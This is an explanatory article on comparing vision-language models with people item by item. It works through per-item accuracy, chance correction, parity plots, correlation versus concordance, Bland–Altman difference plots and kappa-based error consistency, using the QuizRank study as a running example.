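# Comparing vision-language models with people item by item: correlation, parity plots and what agreement can show

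## What is being compared when a model and people answer the same visual questions?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text, or by choosing among supplied texts. For example, a user can show it a photograph of a statue and ask whether the statue is bronze or marble. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a primer on these systems, describes three parts that most current designs share. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, a language model processes those vectors along with the question and writes the answer, and a connecting mechanism lets the language model use the image as it writes. Six of the twenty models tested in *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are dual encoders, a simpler type that converts the image and each candidate text into vectors separately and picks the text that best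 fits the image.

When a vision-language model and a group of people answer the same questions about the same images, researchers usually report two averages, one for the model and one for the people. They can make a finer comparison by checking, question by question, whether the ones that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

### Items, accuracy and chance

The unit of this finer comparison is the item, usually one image with one question, so a chart with three questions makes three items. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) counted this way in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, using 851 items from six tests of chart reading. Other researchers treat an image with a whole quiz as a single item.

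Per-item accuracy is the share of answers to an item that are correct. If ten people each answer a question about a chart once and six are correct, human accuracy on that item is 0.6. A model that answers correctly in six of ten runs also scores 0.6, but its score reflects variation within one system rather than differences between people.

Neither figure means much without the chance level, the average accuracy of blind guessing. When the options are equally likely, chance is one divided by the number of options. Kang and colleagues drew 960 items from ten existing tests whose questions have two to five options, so chance ranges from 20% to 50%. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on a two-option item but well above chance on a five-option one. To give every item the same chance level of 50%, the researchers kept only the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong option. This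 also made the items easier. When they restored the original options on 192 items, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points.

The other common remedy is a correction for guessing. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) applies the standard version, which divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. On a four-option test, someone guessing at random gets three wrong answers for every right one on average, so three wrong answers cancel one right answer. Skipped questions do not affect the score. The correction lowered the mean score of 30 participants from 60.8% to 53.7%. It assumes that people who do not know the answer guess evenly among the options, which is doubtful whenever one wrong option is tempting.

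### Why the averages are not enough

Suppose two observers each answer 75 of 100 items correctly. They may miss the same 25 items, so that they are both right or both wrong on every item. Or they may miss entirely different items, so that they are both right on 50 and only one is right on each of the other 50. Their average accuracy is the same in both cases. If their errors were independent, both would miss about six of the same items by chance, so a small overlap is not evidence of similarity either.

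Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argued in *Beyond accuracy* that two systems can reach similar accuracy in image recognition with very different strategies. They considered this problem most pressing when both systems are close to perfect, because their average accuracies can then barely differ.

Kang and colleagues had people read each question and then look at the image for as long as they liked. Each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most of these people got wrong. For the eleven strongest models that read image and question together, 76% of those items came from three tests that supply only 30% of the whole set. The researchers suspect that the targets in many of these images were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. An average would have included these errors in the overall human error rate without showing where they were concentrated.

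Average scores are a poor guide to performance on single items for models too. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial and physical reasoning, describes two especially hard items, each solved by only one of ten models. Those two models ranked seventh and fourth overall.

### Proportions, single answers and chosen options

The data a study records about each item limit the comparisons anyone can make later. There are three kinds of data, and each needs its own measures.

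Proportions correct are the natural choice when each item has been answered many times. Verma and colleagues calculated the proportion correct on each item for each model and for people, then correlated each model's proportions with the human ones. This method distinguishes an item that 90% of people solve from one that 60% solve, but it discards individual people's answers. A human accuracy of 50% could come from an item that half the people reliably understand, or from a two-option item on which everyone is guessing.

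When each answer is recorded as right or wrong, one person or one model run contributes a 1 or a 0 for each item, so individuals remain separate in the data. Geirhos and colleagues designed error consistency for data of this form. It measures how far two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies predict. Both observers must respond to the same images, but the order of presentation matters little if the researcher can match answers to images afterwards. Both must also make some errors while scoring above chance, because perfect scores leave no errors to compare and guesses carry no information about the image.

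Recording which option was chosen gives more information than recording only whether the answer was right. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) imagine two systems of almost equal accuracy, one of which labels bears as cats while the other labels them as books. Right-or-wrong scoring treats those errors alike. The researchers also compare two students taking a multiple-choice quiz. If both keep picking the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the question itself may be easy to misread. In *Geometric Parrots*, nine of ten models failed one path-finding item, which right-or-wrong scoring records as nine zeros, but six of the nine gave the same answer, the one a reader would reach by ignoring a change that the question introduces.

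Test designers can write wrong options that help explain errors. In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, participants answered questions about charts whose data contradict real-world facts. One option matched the chart and another matched the facts, so choosing the factual option could show that someone had relied on memory instead of the chart.

A researcher can score each chosen option as right or wrong and average the scores into a proportion, but cannot recover the choices from the scores or the scores from the proportion. When an item has only two options, the choice adds no information to the score because there is only one wrong option. Some studies use different kinds of data for models and people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compares a single right or wrong answer from each model with the proportion of ten people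 who recognised the same silhouette.

### Where a model's per-item accuracy comes from

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, normally choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how much these choices vary, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely piece. Athreya and Malladi ran each commercial model in their study once, at temperature 0 where the provider supported it. A single run on a single question can only give a per-item accuracy of 0 or 1.

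A model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different completions, because of how the computing hardware groups requests. Scores can vary too. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), five runs of an identical request to Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.0% accuracy, and the best and worst runs differed by 7 points. An item scored 0 or 1 from a single run may therefore be one that the model gets right only some of the time.

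Running a model repeatedly on the same item gives a graded score for that item. Verma and colleagues presented every item to every model ten times. *SpatiaLab* (2026) averages three runs, which allows four values per item. Kang and colleagues instead averaged over up to five wordings of the prompt, so their figure also reflects a model's sensitivity to phrasing.

Studies that run a model several times on the same question do not always average the results. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, counts a question as solved if a model answers correctly in at least one of three tries. A model with a 30% chance of success on every question would score about 66% by this rule, because it would fail all three tries only 34% of the time. The rule for people was stricter, because a question entered the set only if all three annotators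 answered it correctly. Scores under the two rules are therefore not directly comparable as accuracies.

A graded score can also come from asking several different questions about one image, each once. A model that answers three of five questions correctly scores 0.6 on the image. It might answer the same three correctly every time, so 0.6 is not necessarily its chance of answering any given question correctly.

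### QuizRank as a running example

*QuizRank* (Ji and Adar, 2025) used scores of this last type to help Wikipedia editors choose illustrations. Editors select from a very large stock of free images, often without training in what makes an illustration useful. QuizRank ranks the candidates by how much each one helps someone answer questions about the subject.

A language model picks out visible features of the subject from the text of the Wikipedia article and turns them into multiple-choice questions with four options, without naming the subject. For Donatello's statue of David, one question is about the material, with the options bronze, marble, iron and wood. Quizzes had 4 to 11 questions, most often 5, depending on how much the article describes. A VLM then takes the quiz while viewing one candidate image. Its instructions are to use only what is visible, explain its reasoning, and reply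 "I can't answer that based on the image" where necessary. The image's score is the share of correct answers.

Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, but a model that is allowed to decline can score below that without misreading anything, if it declines when it cannot see the answer.

For the comparison with people, Ji and Adar used 40 concepts, including animals, buildings, foods and works of art. Each concept had three images of the right subject and one distractor, which showed something similar but wrong, such as a Chinese alligator instead of a caiman. Each image with its whole quiz counted as one item, for a total of 160. The main model, GPT-4o, both wrote and took the quizzes. OpenAI released it in 2024, and it is several generations old by late 2026. The human answers came from 320 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each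 person received five random concepts, with one image and its quiz for each. Ji and Adar aimed to have two people assess every image.

A worked example in the paper shows that close scores can come from correct answers to different questions. The example is about gujia, a folded Indian pastry, and uses a distractor image of chandrakala, a round one. GPT-4o answered three of five questions correctly with the gujia image (0.6) and two of five with the chandrakala image (0.4), but it answered only one question, about the colour of the finished pastry, correctly with both. The scoring also uses gujia as the standard for both images, so "round" counted as an error for the chandrakala image, although the pastry in it is round.

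Ji and Adar present the human comparison as a parity plot. Each point is one image, with human accuracy on one axis and model accuracy on the other, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. They report a correlation of 0.61 and take it as support for using the model in place of human quiz-takers.

### What the comparison is for

How much agreement is enough depends on the use. QuizRank needs a model to stand in for human viewers only to rank the images of a single concept. Ji and Adar point out that if the model scores higher than people on every image, the ranking will probably stay the same. Athreya and Malladi consider more demanding uses, in which models stand in for human readers to screen chart designs or recommend ways to display data. A designer who wants to know what share of readers will misread a chart needs a model whose accuracy scores match people's in value as well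 as in rank order.

Verma and colleagues want scientific models that take the same inputs as a person, produce matching behaviour, and help to explain it. A system that answers everything correctly would be a bad model of human chart reading, because people make mistakes. A good model's errors have to match people's, preferably down to the wrong option chosen. But Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as a necessary, not sufficient, condition for similar strategies.

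Developers looking for unexpected failures want disagreement, specifically items that people solve easily and a model does not. Su and colleagues included only questions that all three annotators had solved. The best of the eight models they tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries, and none solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Correlating model accuracy with human accuracy would not help here, because human accuracy does not vary from item to item.

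This use does require a reliable estimate of human accuracy on each item. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, had 30 adults answer the same 60 items. It labels an item easy for humans if at least 80% of them answered correctly and hard if fewer than 70% did, then counts how many of two models solved it. With 30 people, the estimate for an item whose true human accuracy is 75% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so chance alone could put the item under either label.

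## What does a parity plot show that a correlation does not?

Ji and Adar report a correlation of 0.61 for QuizRank, which means that GPT-4o tended to score well on the images on which people scored well. The correlation does not show how close the scores were. Over all 160 images, GPT-4o averaged 57% and people averaged about 40%, and the correlation would be the same if every human score were 17 points higher. A parity plot shows a gap like this, along with other patterns that the coefficient does not capture, since very different sets of points can have the same correlation.

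### Building the plot

A parity plot for five images, A to E, each with its own quiz, has one point per image. Human accuracy (h) is on the horizontal axis and model accuracy (v) is on the vertical axis, and both axes run from 0 to 1 at the same scale. The parity line is the diagonal where v equals h. If a point is above the line, the model did better than people on that image, and the point's vertical distance from the line is the size of the gap.

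The parity line is the diagonal where the model's and people's values are equal, not a line of best fit. A fitted line passes through the middle of the points wherever they lie, so it can make a poor match look good. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, recommended the same kind of plot to medical researchers who want to know whether a new instrument can replace an old one. They called the diagonal the line of equality and advised leaving out the fitted line.

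Suppose people score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on the five images, and a model scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The points form a straight line parallel to the parity line, so the correlation is 1 even though the model's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher than people's on every image.

### Measures of order and measures of closeness

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, is the covariance of the human and model accuracies divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average across items of (human accuracy − human mean) × (model accuracy − model mean). The coefficient is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value*, a guide to numerical data, gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which correlate perfectly although the numbers differ.

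Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. It is 1 whenever the model puts the items in the same order as people do, even if the points follow a curve.

Two other measures describe closeness. The mean difference, the average of v − h, gives the direction and size of an overall offset, but positive and negative gaps can cancel. The root-mean-square difference avoids this by squaring each gap, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Its square equals the squared mean difference (the part due to an overall offset) plus the variance of the differences (the part due to gaps that vary between items).

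Lin's concordance correlation coefficient combines order and closeness in one number. *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), the paper that introduced it, defines it by reference to the 45-degree line. The formula is:

2·cov(h,v) / (var h + var v + (mean h − mean v)²)

If every point is on the parity line, the covariance equals both variances, the means are equal, and the concordance is 1. A difference in means or in spread makes the denominator larger relative to the covariance. In the five-image example, both variances and the covariance are 0.02 (dividing by the number of items), and the squared difference between the means is 0.04, so the concordance is 0.04 / 0.08, or 0.50.

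*Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* rewrites concordance as Pearson's r multiplied by a penalty for differences in mean and spread, so concordance can never be further from zero than r. *imply*, a paper on a method for analysing mixed cell samples, writes it as 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference to the value expected if the two sets of scores were independent. The second version shows a weakness of concordance. If the items vary more in difficulty, the expected value for independent scores rises, so concordance rises even when the gaps stay the same. With human scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a model still 20 points higher on each item, concordance is 0.80 instead of 0.50.

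Pearson's r also depends on the range of the data. Bland and Altman found a correlation of 0.94 between two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. When they split the sample at a reading of 500 litres per minute, the correlation was 0.88 in the lower part and 0.90 in the upper part. They remark that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in each part than in the whole sample. Root-mean-square difference does not depend on the range in this way, and it is easier to judge because it is in percentage points.

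High correlations without parity also occur in current AI research. *FindLink* (2026) compares the average scores that people and an AI judge gave 12 systems on the same 24 questions. The correlation is 0.958, but one system received 3.48 out of 5 from people and 2.25 from the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI systems that grade medical work, found that correlations between judge and expert scores in 13 studies ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. It advises readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately, because correlation mainly reflects whether the judge ranks the work in the same order as the experts.

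### Patterns to look for

The table keeps the human scores from the five-image example (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and pairs them with four invented models.

| Pattern | Model accuracy on A to E | Pearson | Spearman | Mean difference | Root-mean-square difference | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Tilt | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
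| Scatter | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Flattening near 1 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | +0.33 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

A constant offset puts the points parallel to the parity line, while a tilt makes them cross it. The tilted model in the table does worse than people on images that people find hard and better on images that people find easy. Its average is therefore identical to theirs, and comparing averages would not reveal the tilt. Scatter means that the gap between the model and people varies from item to item without a clear trend.

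The scattered model has the lowest correlation of the four but also the smallest typical gap. Someone choosing by correlation would reject it, even though it predicts human accuracy best. The tilted and scattered models have the same concordance for different reasons, so concordance can't replace the plot either.

The points often flatten near 1 when a model is much stronger than the people, because its scores have little room to rise once it answers nearly everything correctly. In the invented example, Spearman's correlation is still 1 despite the flattening. If the model's last three scores were all 1.0, they would no longer distinguish those images.

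Points can also form separate clusters. QuizRank's 40 distractor images have published averages of 0.26 for people and 0.30 for the model, which puts their centre almost on the parity line. The 120 correct images average 0.44 for people and 0.66 for the model, well above the line. A correlation over all the images partly reflects the distance between the two centres, so readers need to see which group each point belongs to.

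A small cluster far from the line can be worth examining item by item. Kang and colleagues found 18 items that all eleven of their strongest models answered correctly and that at most half of the people did. Nine of the 18 came from one test, V\*, so it may be best to look for something particular to that test before drawing conclusions about human vision in general. The opposite corner contains items that people get right and a model misses. Their number ranged from 28 for Gemini-3.8-Flash to 290 to 353 for the models that process the image without reading the question.

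Finally, points may pile up at certain values. If a model answers one question per image, once, all its points lie in two rows, at 0 and 1. Having few people answer each item has a similar effect. When Kang and colleagues split their data by image size, each combination of item and viewing condition had only one to four responses, and the median agreement among participants was 100%. They attribute this to the small counts, since a single response always agrees with itself. If points pile up at chance, such as 25% on four-option questions, many of those answers may be guesses. In that case, two observers who both score 25% need not have anything in common.

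### How close are the scores in QuizRank?

Ji and Adar report a Pearson correlation of 0.6125 between GPT-4o and people, with p < 0.001. The p-value adds little because it is evidence only that some relationship exists, and Bland and Altman point out that two methods designed to measure the same thing would almost certainly be related.

QuizRank reports a mean accuracy on the correct images of 0.44 for people (standard deviation 0.18) and 0.66 for the model (0.23). On the distractor images, the means were 0.26 for people (0.14) and 0.30 for the model (0.19). The figures that follow are calculations from these summaries, not results that Ji and Adar published.

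Three quarters of the images are correct, so the overall human mean is 0.75 × 0.44 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.395. The same calculation gives 0.57 for the model, so the mean difference is 0.175.

The overall variance has two parts: the average variance within the two groups, and the variance that comes from the distance between their means. For people this is 0.75 × 0.18² + 0.25 × 0.14² + 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.44 − 0.26)², or about 0.035. For the model it is about 0.073. The standard deviations are therefore 0.19 and 0.27. Multiplying them by the reported correlation gives a covariance of about 0.031, and the concordance is:

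2 × 0.031 / (0.035 + 0.073 + 0.175²) ≈ 0.45

Rounding in the published figures could shift this by 0.01 or 0.02. If the two means were equal and nothing else changed, concordance would be 0.57. So most of the drop from 0.61 to 0.45 comes from the model's higher average, and a smaller part from its wider spread. The root-mean-square difference is about 0.28, so a typical gap between the model and people is more than a quarter of the scale.

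Whether a concordance of 0.45 is low depends on what one expects. *Comprehensive Agreement Analysis of Colorimetric and Turbidimetric Total Protein Assays*, which compares two laboratory tests, rates anything below 0.90 as poor. Penn State's statistics course page *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* describes researchers who wanted to draw blood from sleeping volunteers every two hours instead of every hour, and who considered a concordance of 0.95 between the two schedules excellent. These standards suit instruments that measure one physical quantity precisely. In QuizRank, human accuracy on an image is based on about two people's answers, so sampling noise would keep concordance well below 0.90 even for a very good model. The 0.45 is still a reason not to read GPT-4o's score as an estimate of the human score.

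Ji and Adar repeated the comparison with LLaMA-4-Scout, a model from Meta with downloadable weights, and obtained a correlation with people of 0.613, almost identical to GPT-4o's. The two models' parity plots could still differ, because lowering all of one model's scores by 20 points would not change its correlation. Ji and Adar also compared the models directly by calculating the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the four images in each concept. It was at least 0.6 for 32 of the 40 concepts and perfect for 26. This is good evidence that the models rank images similarly to each other, but it doesn't show whether either ranks them as people do.

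### Plotting the differences

When two measures agree fairly well, the points on a parity plot cluster along the diagonal and the remaining differences are hard to see. A Bland–Altman plot makes them easier to see by plotting the difference, v − h, against the average of h and v, so that parity is a horizontal line at zero. Other horizontal lines mark the mean difference and the limits of agreement, which lie 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below the mean. About 95% of items should fall between these limits if the differences are roughly normally distributed, with a similar mean and spread across the range.

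Readings from the two breathing meters had a correlation of 0.94 and a mean difference of only 2 litres per minute. But the limits of agreement ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute, on readings mostly between 250 and 650. Bland and Altman judged differences this large unacceptable for clinical purposes. They also recommended deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, because that can't be determined statistically.

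The QuizRank summaries imply that the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.21, which puts the limits at roughly −0.25 and +0.60. The model's score on an image could plausibly be from 25 points below the human score to 60 points above it.

These limits are only a rough guide, because the gap varies across the range. It averages 22 points on the correct images and 4 on the distractor images. A difference plot makes such a trend easier to see. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* illustrates this with two versions of one dataset. In the second version, one rater scores low cases higher and high cases lower than the other rater does. The Spearman correlations are 0.93 and 0.94, and the problem is obvious in the difference plot but not in the scatter plots.

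Putting human accuracy h on the horizontal axis is misleading, even though people are the standard of comparison. Bland and Altman's *Comparing methods of measurement* (1995) explains that the difference v − h contains h with a minus sign. If people happen to do unusually well on an item, its point moves right and down, which creates a spurious downward trend. If the two measures have equal spread and correlation r, the spurious correlation between the difference and h is −√((1 − r)/2). At QuizRank's r of 0.61, that would be −0.44. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the model's advantage is greatest on the images people find hardest.

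Bland and Altman demonstrated the problem with 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one taken at the finger and one at the arm. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading and +0.17 with their average. The QuizRank summaries give equally confusing results. The difference, model minus human accuracy, has a correlation of −0.10 with human accuracy, +0.72 with model accuracy and +0.43 with their average.

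The average is the safest of the three choices, but it can still mislead. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* notes that any difference in variance between the two measures produces a trend on a Bland–Altman plot. A real tilt makes the variances unequal, but so does extra noise in one measure. In QuizRank, the model's score on an image comes from one pass through a short quiz, while the human score usually averages two people's attempts, so noise may explain some of the model's larger spread. Noise cannot easily explain the contrast between 22 points and 4, because those are averages over many images.

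Unlike blood pressure, accuracy is also limited to values between 0 and 1. If h and v average 0.9, they can differ by at most 0.2, because neither can exceed 1. The range of possible differences therefore narrows towards both ends of a difference plot, so a narrow band of differences among very easy items is not evidence of especially good agreement.

### What noise in human accuracy does to the plot

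If a model's accuracy on every item equaled the share of the whole population that would answer correctly, all its points would be on the parity line given unlimited data. But if the true human accuracies average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a researcher asks only ten people about each item, sampling noise adds a variance of about 0.02 to the true variance of 0.04. This spreads out the measured human accuracies horizontally but leaves the model's accuracies unchanged.

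A line fitted to predict model accuracy from measured human accuracy will now have a slope of about two thirds instead of 1. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in epidemiology, gives the general rule that random error in the horizontal variable multiplies the slope by the true variance divided by the total variance. Here, that ratio is the reliability of the human accuracies, the share of their variance that is not sampling noise. Items on which the ten people scored 0.9 would have an average model accuracy of about 0.76, and items on which they scored 0.1 would average about 0.24. The model would appear less accurate than people on easy items and more accurate on hard ones, although it matches the population exactly.

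The explanation is regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says that whenever two paired measures are not perfectly correlated, an extreme value on one tends to be paired with a less extreme value on the other. If ten people averaged 0.9 on an item, the sample was more likely lucky than unlucky. The item's true accuracy is probably lower than 0.9, and the model's score reflects that lower accuracy.

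Averaging more runs of the model reduces noise on the vertical axis, but noise on the horizontal axis still biases the fitted relationship, however many points there are. *Regression to the mean can explain saturation of geomagnetic storms* makes the same point about the solar wind's effect on the Earth's magnetic field. The bias can even make a relationship appear to level off at high values. On a parity plot, a similar bend could look like a model reaching its limit on the easiest items.

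The line fitted to QuizRank's data, calculated from the same summaries, has a slope of 0.88, which taken at face value suggests a nearly constant offset. If half the variance in human accuracy were noise, removing it would double the slope to about 1.8, which is a steep tilt. A line through the averages of the two groups has a slope of 2, which also suggests a steep tilt.

Selecting items by their human accuracy has similar consequences. At most half of Kang and colleagues' participants answered 18 of the items correctly. Some of these items probably scored that low only because this sample of people happened to do badly on them, so a new group would probably do somewhat better on the 18 items overall. Researchers can guard against this by using data from one half of the participants to choose the extreme items and data from the other half to measure human accuracy on them.

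### What a good plot carries

Each point should have horizontal and vertical error bars, or the plot should at least show a typical pair in a corner. A human accuracy of 0.6 based on ten independent answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the point could easily belong on the other side of the parity line. The usual formula wrongly gives an error of zero when all the answers are correct or all are wrong. A better method for these cases, such as the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 72% to 100% for ten correct answers out of ten. The caption should state which sources of variation the bars cover, such as people, questions or model runs.

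A parity plot should mark chance level with a line on each axis. QuizRank's questions have four options, so both lines belong at 25%, close to the average human accuracy of 26% on the distractor images. If items have different numbers of options, their chance levels differ, and the plot should separate them by panel or marker.

A parity plot should show where points overlap. Two people who each answer a five-question quiz can produce only 11 different average scores, and a single run of a model can produce only six, so the plot has only 66 possible positions. Five is the most common quiz length in QuizRank, so some of its 160 points are likely to overlap. Drawing larger dots where several points coincide, or shifting each point slightly at random, keeps several images from looking like one. The caption should state the size of any random shift, since readers will otherwise take it for data.

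It also helps to print the mean difference and root-mean-square difference beside the correlation, and to give groups of items distinct markers, as Ji and Adar do with blue circles for correct images and red asterisks for distractors.

### Which measure fits which purpose?

Ji and Adar defend the model's higher scores on the grounds that QuizRank needs only the right order of images. They argue that the model may have a higher baseline than people, but the same model evaluates every image, so no particular image is likely to gain an advantage. They suggest that people may have scored lower because they were less attentive or less familiar with the subjects, or that the model may be better at reasoning through the options.

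The argument holds for a constant offset, which leaves every ranking unchanged. It would also hold if the offset differed between concepts, because QuizRank only ranks images of the same concept against each other. But the model's offset is not constant within a concept. If the model simply started from a higher baseline, it should also lead on distractor images, but its lead there is 4 points and not statistically significant, compared with 22 points on correct images.

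This inequality should help QuizRank reject pictures of the wrong subject, because the model separates correct images from distractors by 36 points on average, twice the 18 points for people. Choosing among several pictures of the right subject is harder, and the model can choose differently from people even if it outscores them on every image. Suppose people score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three images of a bridge, and the model scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. The model scores highest on the second image, but people learn most from the first. The ranking is reliable only if the offset varies less between images than the human scores do.

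The correlation of 0.61 does not show whether that condition holds. It covers images of 40 different concepts, and some quizzes are presumably easier for both people and the model. These differences in difficulty raise the correlation but don't help anyone choose between two pictures of the same bridge. A more relevant test would take each pair of correct images of the same concept and count how often the model prefers the one that people scored higher on. Three images per concept give three pairs, or 120 in all, though with about two people per image, many of the human preferences would be uncertain. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence better supports using QuizRank to filter out images of the wrong subject than to find the best image of the right one.

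A similar defence appears in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4o grades other models' descriptions of scientific figures. On 120 descriptions, its scores averaged 15 points out of 100 below those of human graders, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers write that these offsets do not alter the ranking of the models. But the gap ranged from 9.4 points for one model to 25.6 for another, and the Spearman correlation between the human and automated rankings of the four models was 0.80. If there were no ties, exactly two adjacent models swapped places.

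Unequal offsets are not always harmful. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, an AI judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers concluded that it did not affect their results. They were still right to check, because anyone who uses one judge to compare two groups needs to know the offset for each.

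A chart designer who wants to predict human accuracy needs predictions that are close to the real values as well as in the right order. *Using Vision + Language Models to Predict Item Difficulty* (2026) tested three predictors of how easy chart questions are for people. For each, it reported the mean absolute error on 154 items, which is the average size of the gap between predicted and actual easiness, regardless of direction. The error was 0.34 using only the question's text, 0.28 using only the image, and 0.22 using both. The image-only predictor tended to give higher easiness scores, with a peak around 0.85 to 0.9. If those scores were too high by a similar amount throughout, a correlation would not reveal it.

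If a model is not at parity, rescaling its scores may help, but subtracting the average offset can be insufficient. For QuizRank, using the model's raw score to predict the human score gives a root-mean-square error of 0.28. Subtracting the average offset of 0.175 from every score reduces the error to 0.21, but predicting the human average of 0.395 for every image reduces it further, to 0.19. The model's scores are too spread out, so after the shift its high scores are too high and its low scores are too low.

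The best straight-line correction multiplies the model's score by 0.43 and adds 0.15, so a model score of 0.8 predicts a human score of about 0.49. This reduces the error to 0.15, a modest improvement on the constant guess. Part of the remaining error is noise in the human scores, which no correction can remove.

Even an error of 0.15 is optimistic, because the line was fitted to the same 160 images on which the error was calculated. The error also depends on the mixture of three correct images to every distractor. An editor's candidate images may include hardly any that show the wrong subject, and a line fitted only to correct images could have a different slope and height. A fair test would fit the line to images of one set of concepts, apply it unchanged to images of other concepts, and compare its error there with the error from predicting the first set's average human score for every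 image.

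## How is agreement measured when each answer is simply right or wrong?

If one person and one model each answer every item once, every point on a parity plot lies in one of four corners: both right, both wrong, only the person right, or only the model right. The useful information is the number of items in each corner, and error consistency combines those four counts into a single number.

### Calculating error consistency

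Suppose a person answers 80 of 100 items correctly, a model answers 90 correctly, and their results overlap like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Observed agreement is the share of items on which the two are both right or both wrong. Here it is 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82.

Some of that agreement would occur even if the person's result on each item were independent of the model's. They would then both be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 0.74.

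Kappa is the excess of observed over expected agreement, divided by the excess that perfect agreement would give:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

Kappa is 1 if the two observers always succeed and fail together, 0 if they agree as often as independent observers would, and negative if they agree less often than that. Agreement of 82% looks high only because both are usually right. The evidence that they are similar is that both missed the same six items, when two would be expected by chance. At higher accuracies, chance accounts for even more of the agreement. Athreya and Malladi point out that two independent observers who are each 95% correct agree on 90.5% of items.

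Counting disagreements gives the same kappa. The person and the model disagree on 18 items, while independent observers would disagree on 26. The ratio 18/26 is 0.69, which equals 1 − kappa. Kang and colleagues estimate this ratio by simulation. For each model, they generate 100 artificial responders that have the same accuracy but make their errors on random items.

### From rating scales to human–machine comparison

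Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how much two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to right and wrong answers to compare people with machines. They drew on the hearing researcher David Green's argument that a theory of perception should predict responses on individual trials as well as averages.

Their data came from ten people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The machines were convolutional neural networks, an older type of image classifier with no language model. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and naming the shape counted as correct. On these, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33, while ResNet-50, a standard network, averaged 0.07 with people. CORnet-S, which its developers had presented as the best current model of object recognition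 in the primate brain, also averaged 0.07 with people, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The researchers concluded that the networks were very likely using different strategies from people.

A positive kappa can have causes unrelated to perception. If all participants see the items in the same order, they may all make more errors on the last items because they are tired. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a new random order for each person.

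### Why unequal accuracies limit kappa

Kappa cannot reach 1 when the accuracies are 80% and 90%. The person missed 20 items and the model missed 10, so they must disagree on at least 10. Observed agreement is then at most 0.90, and kappa is at most (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.62. It reaches that value only if the person also missed every item that the model missed. If they shared no errors, agreement would be 0.70 and kappa −0.15. The 0.31 in the example is therefore half of the maximum, which is stronger agreement than the same value would indicate if kappa could reach 1.

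As Geirhos and colleagues show, observed agreement can never exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. If p is the lower accuracy and q the higher, it follows that the maximum kappa is:

2p(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq)

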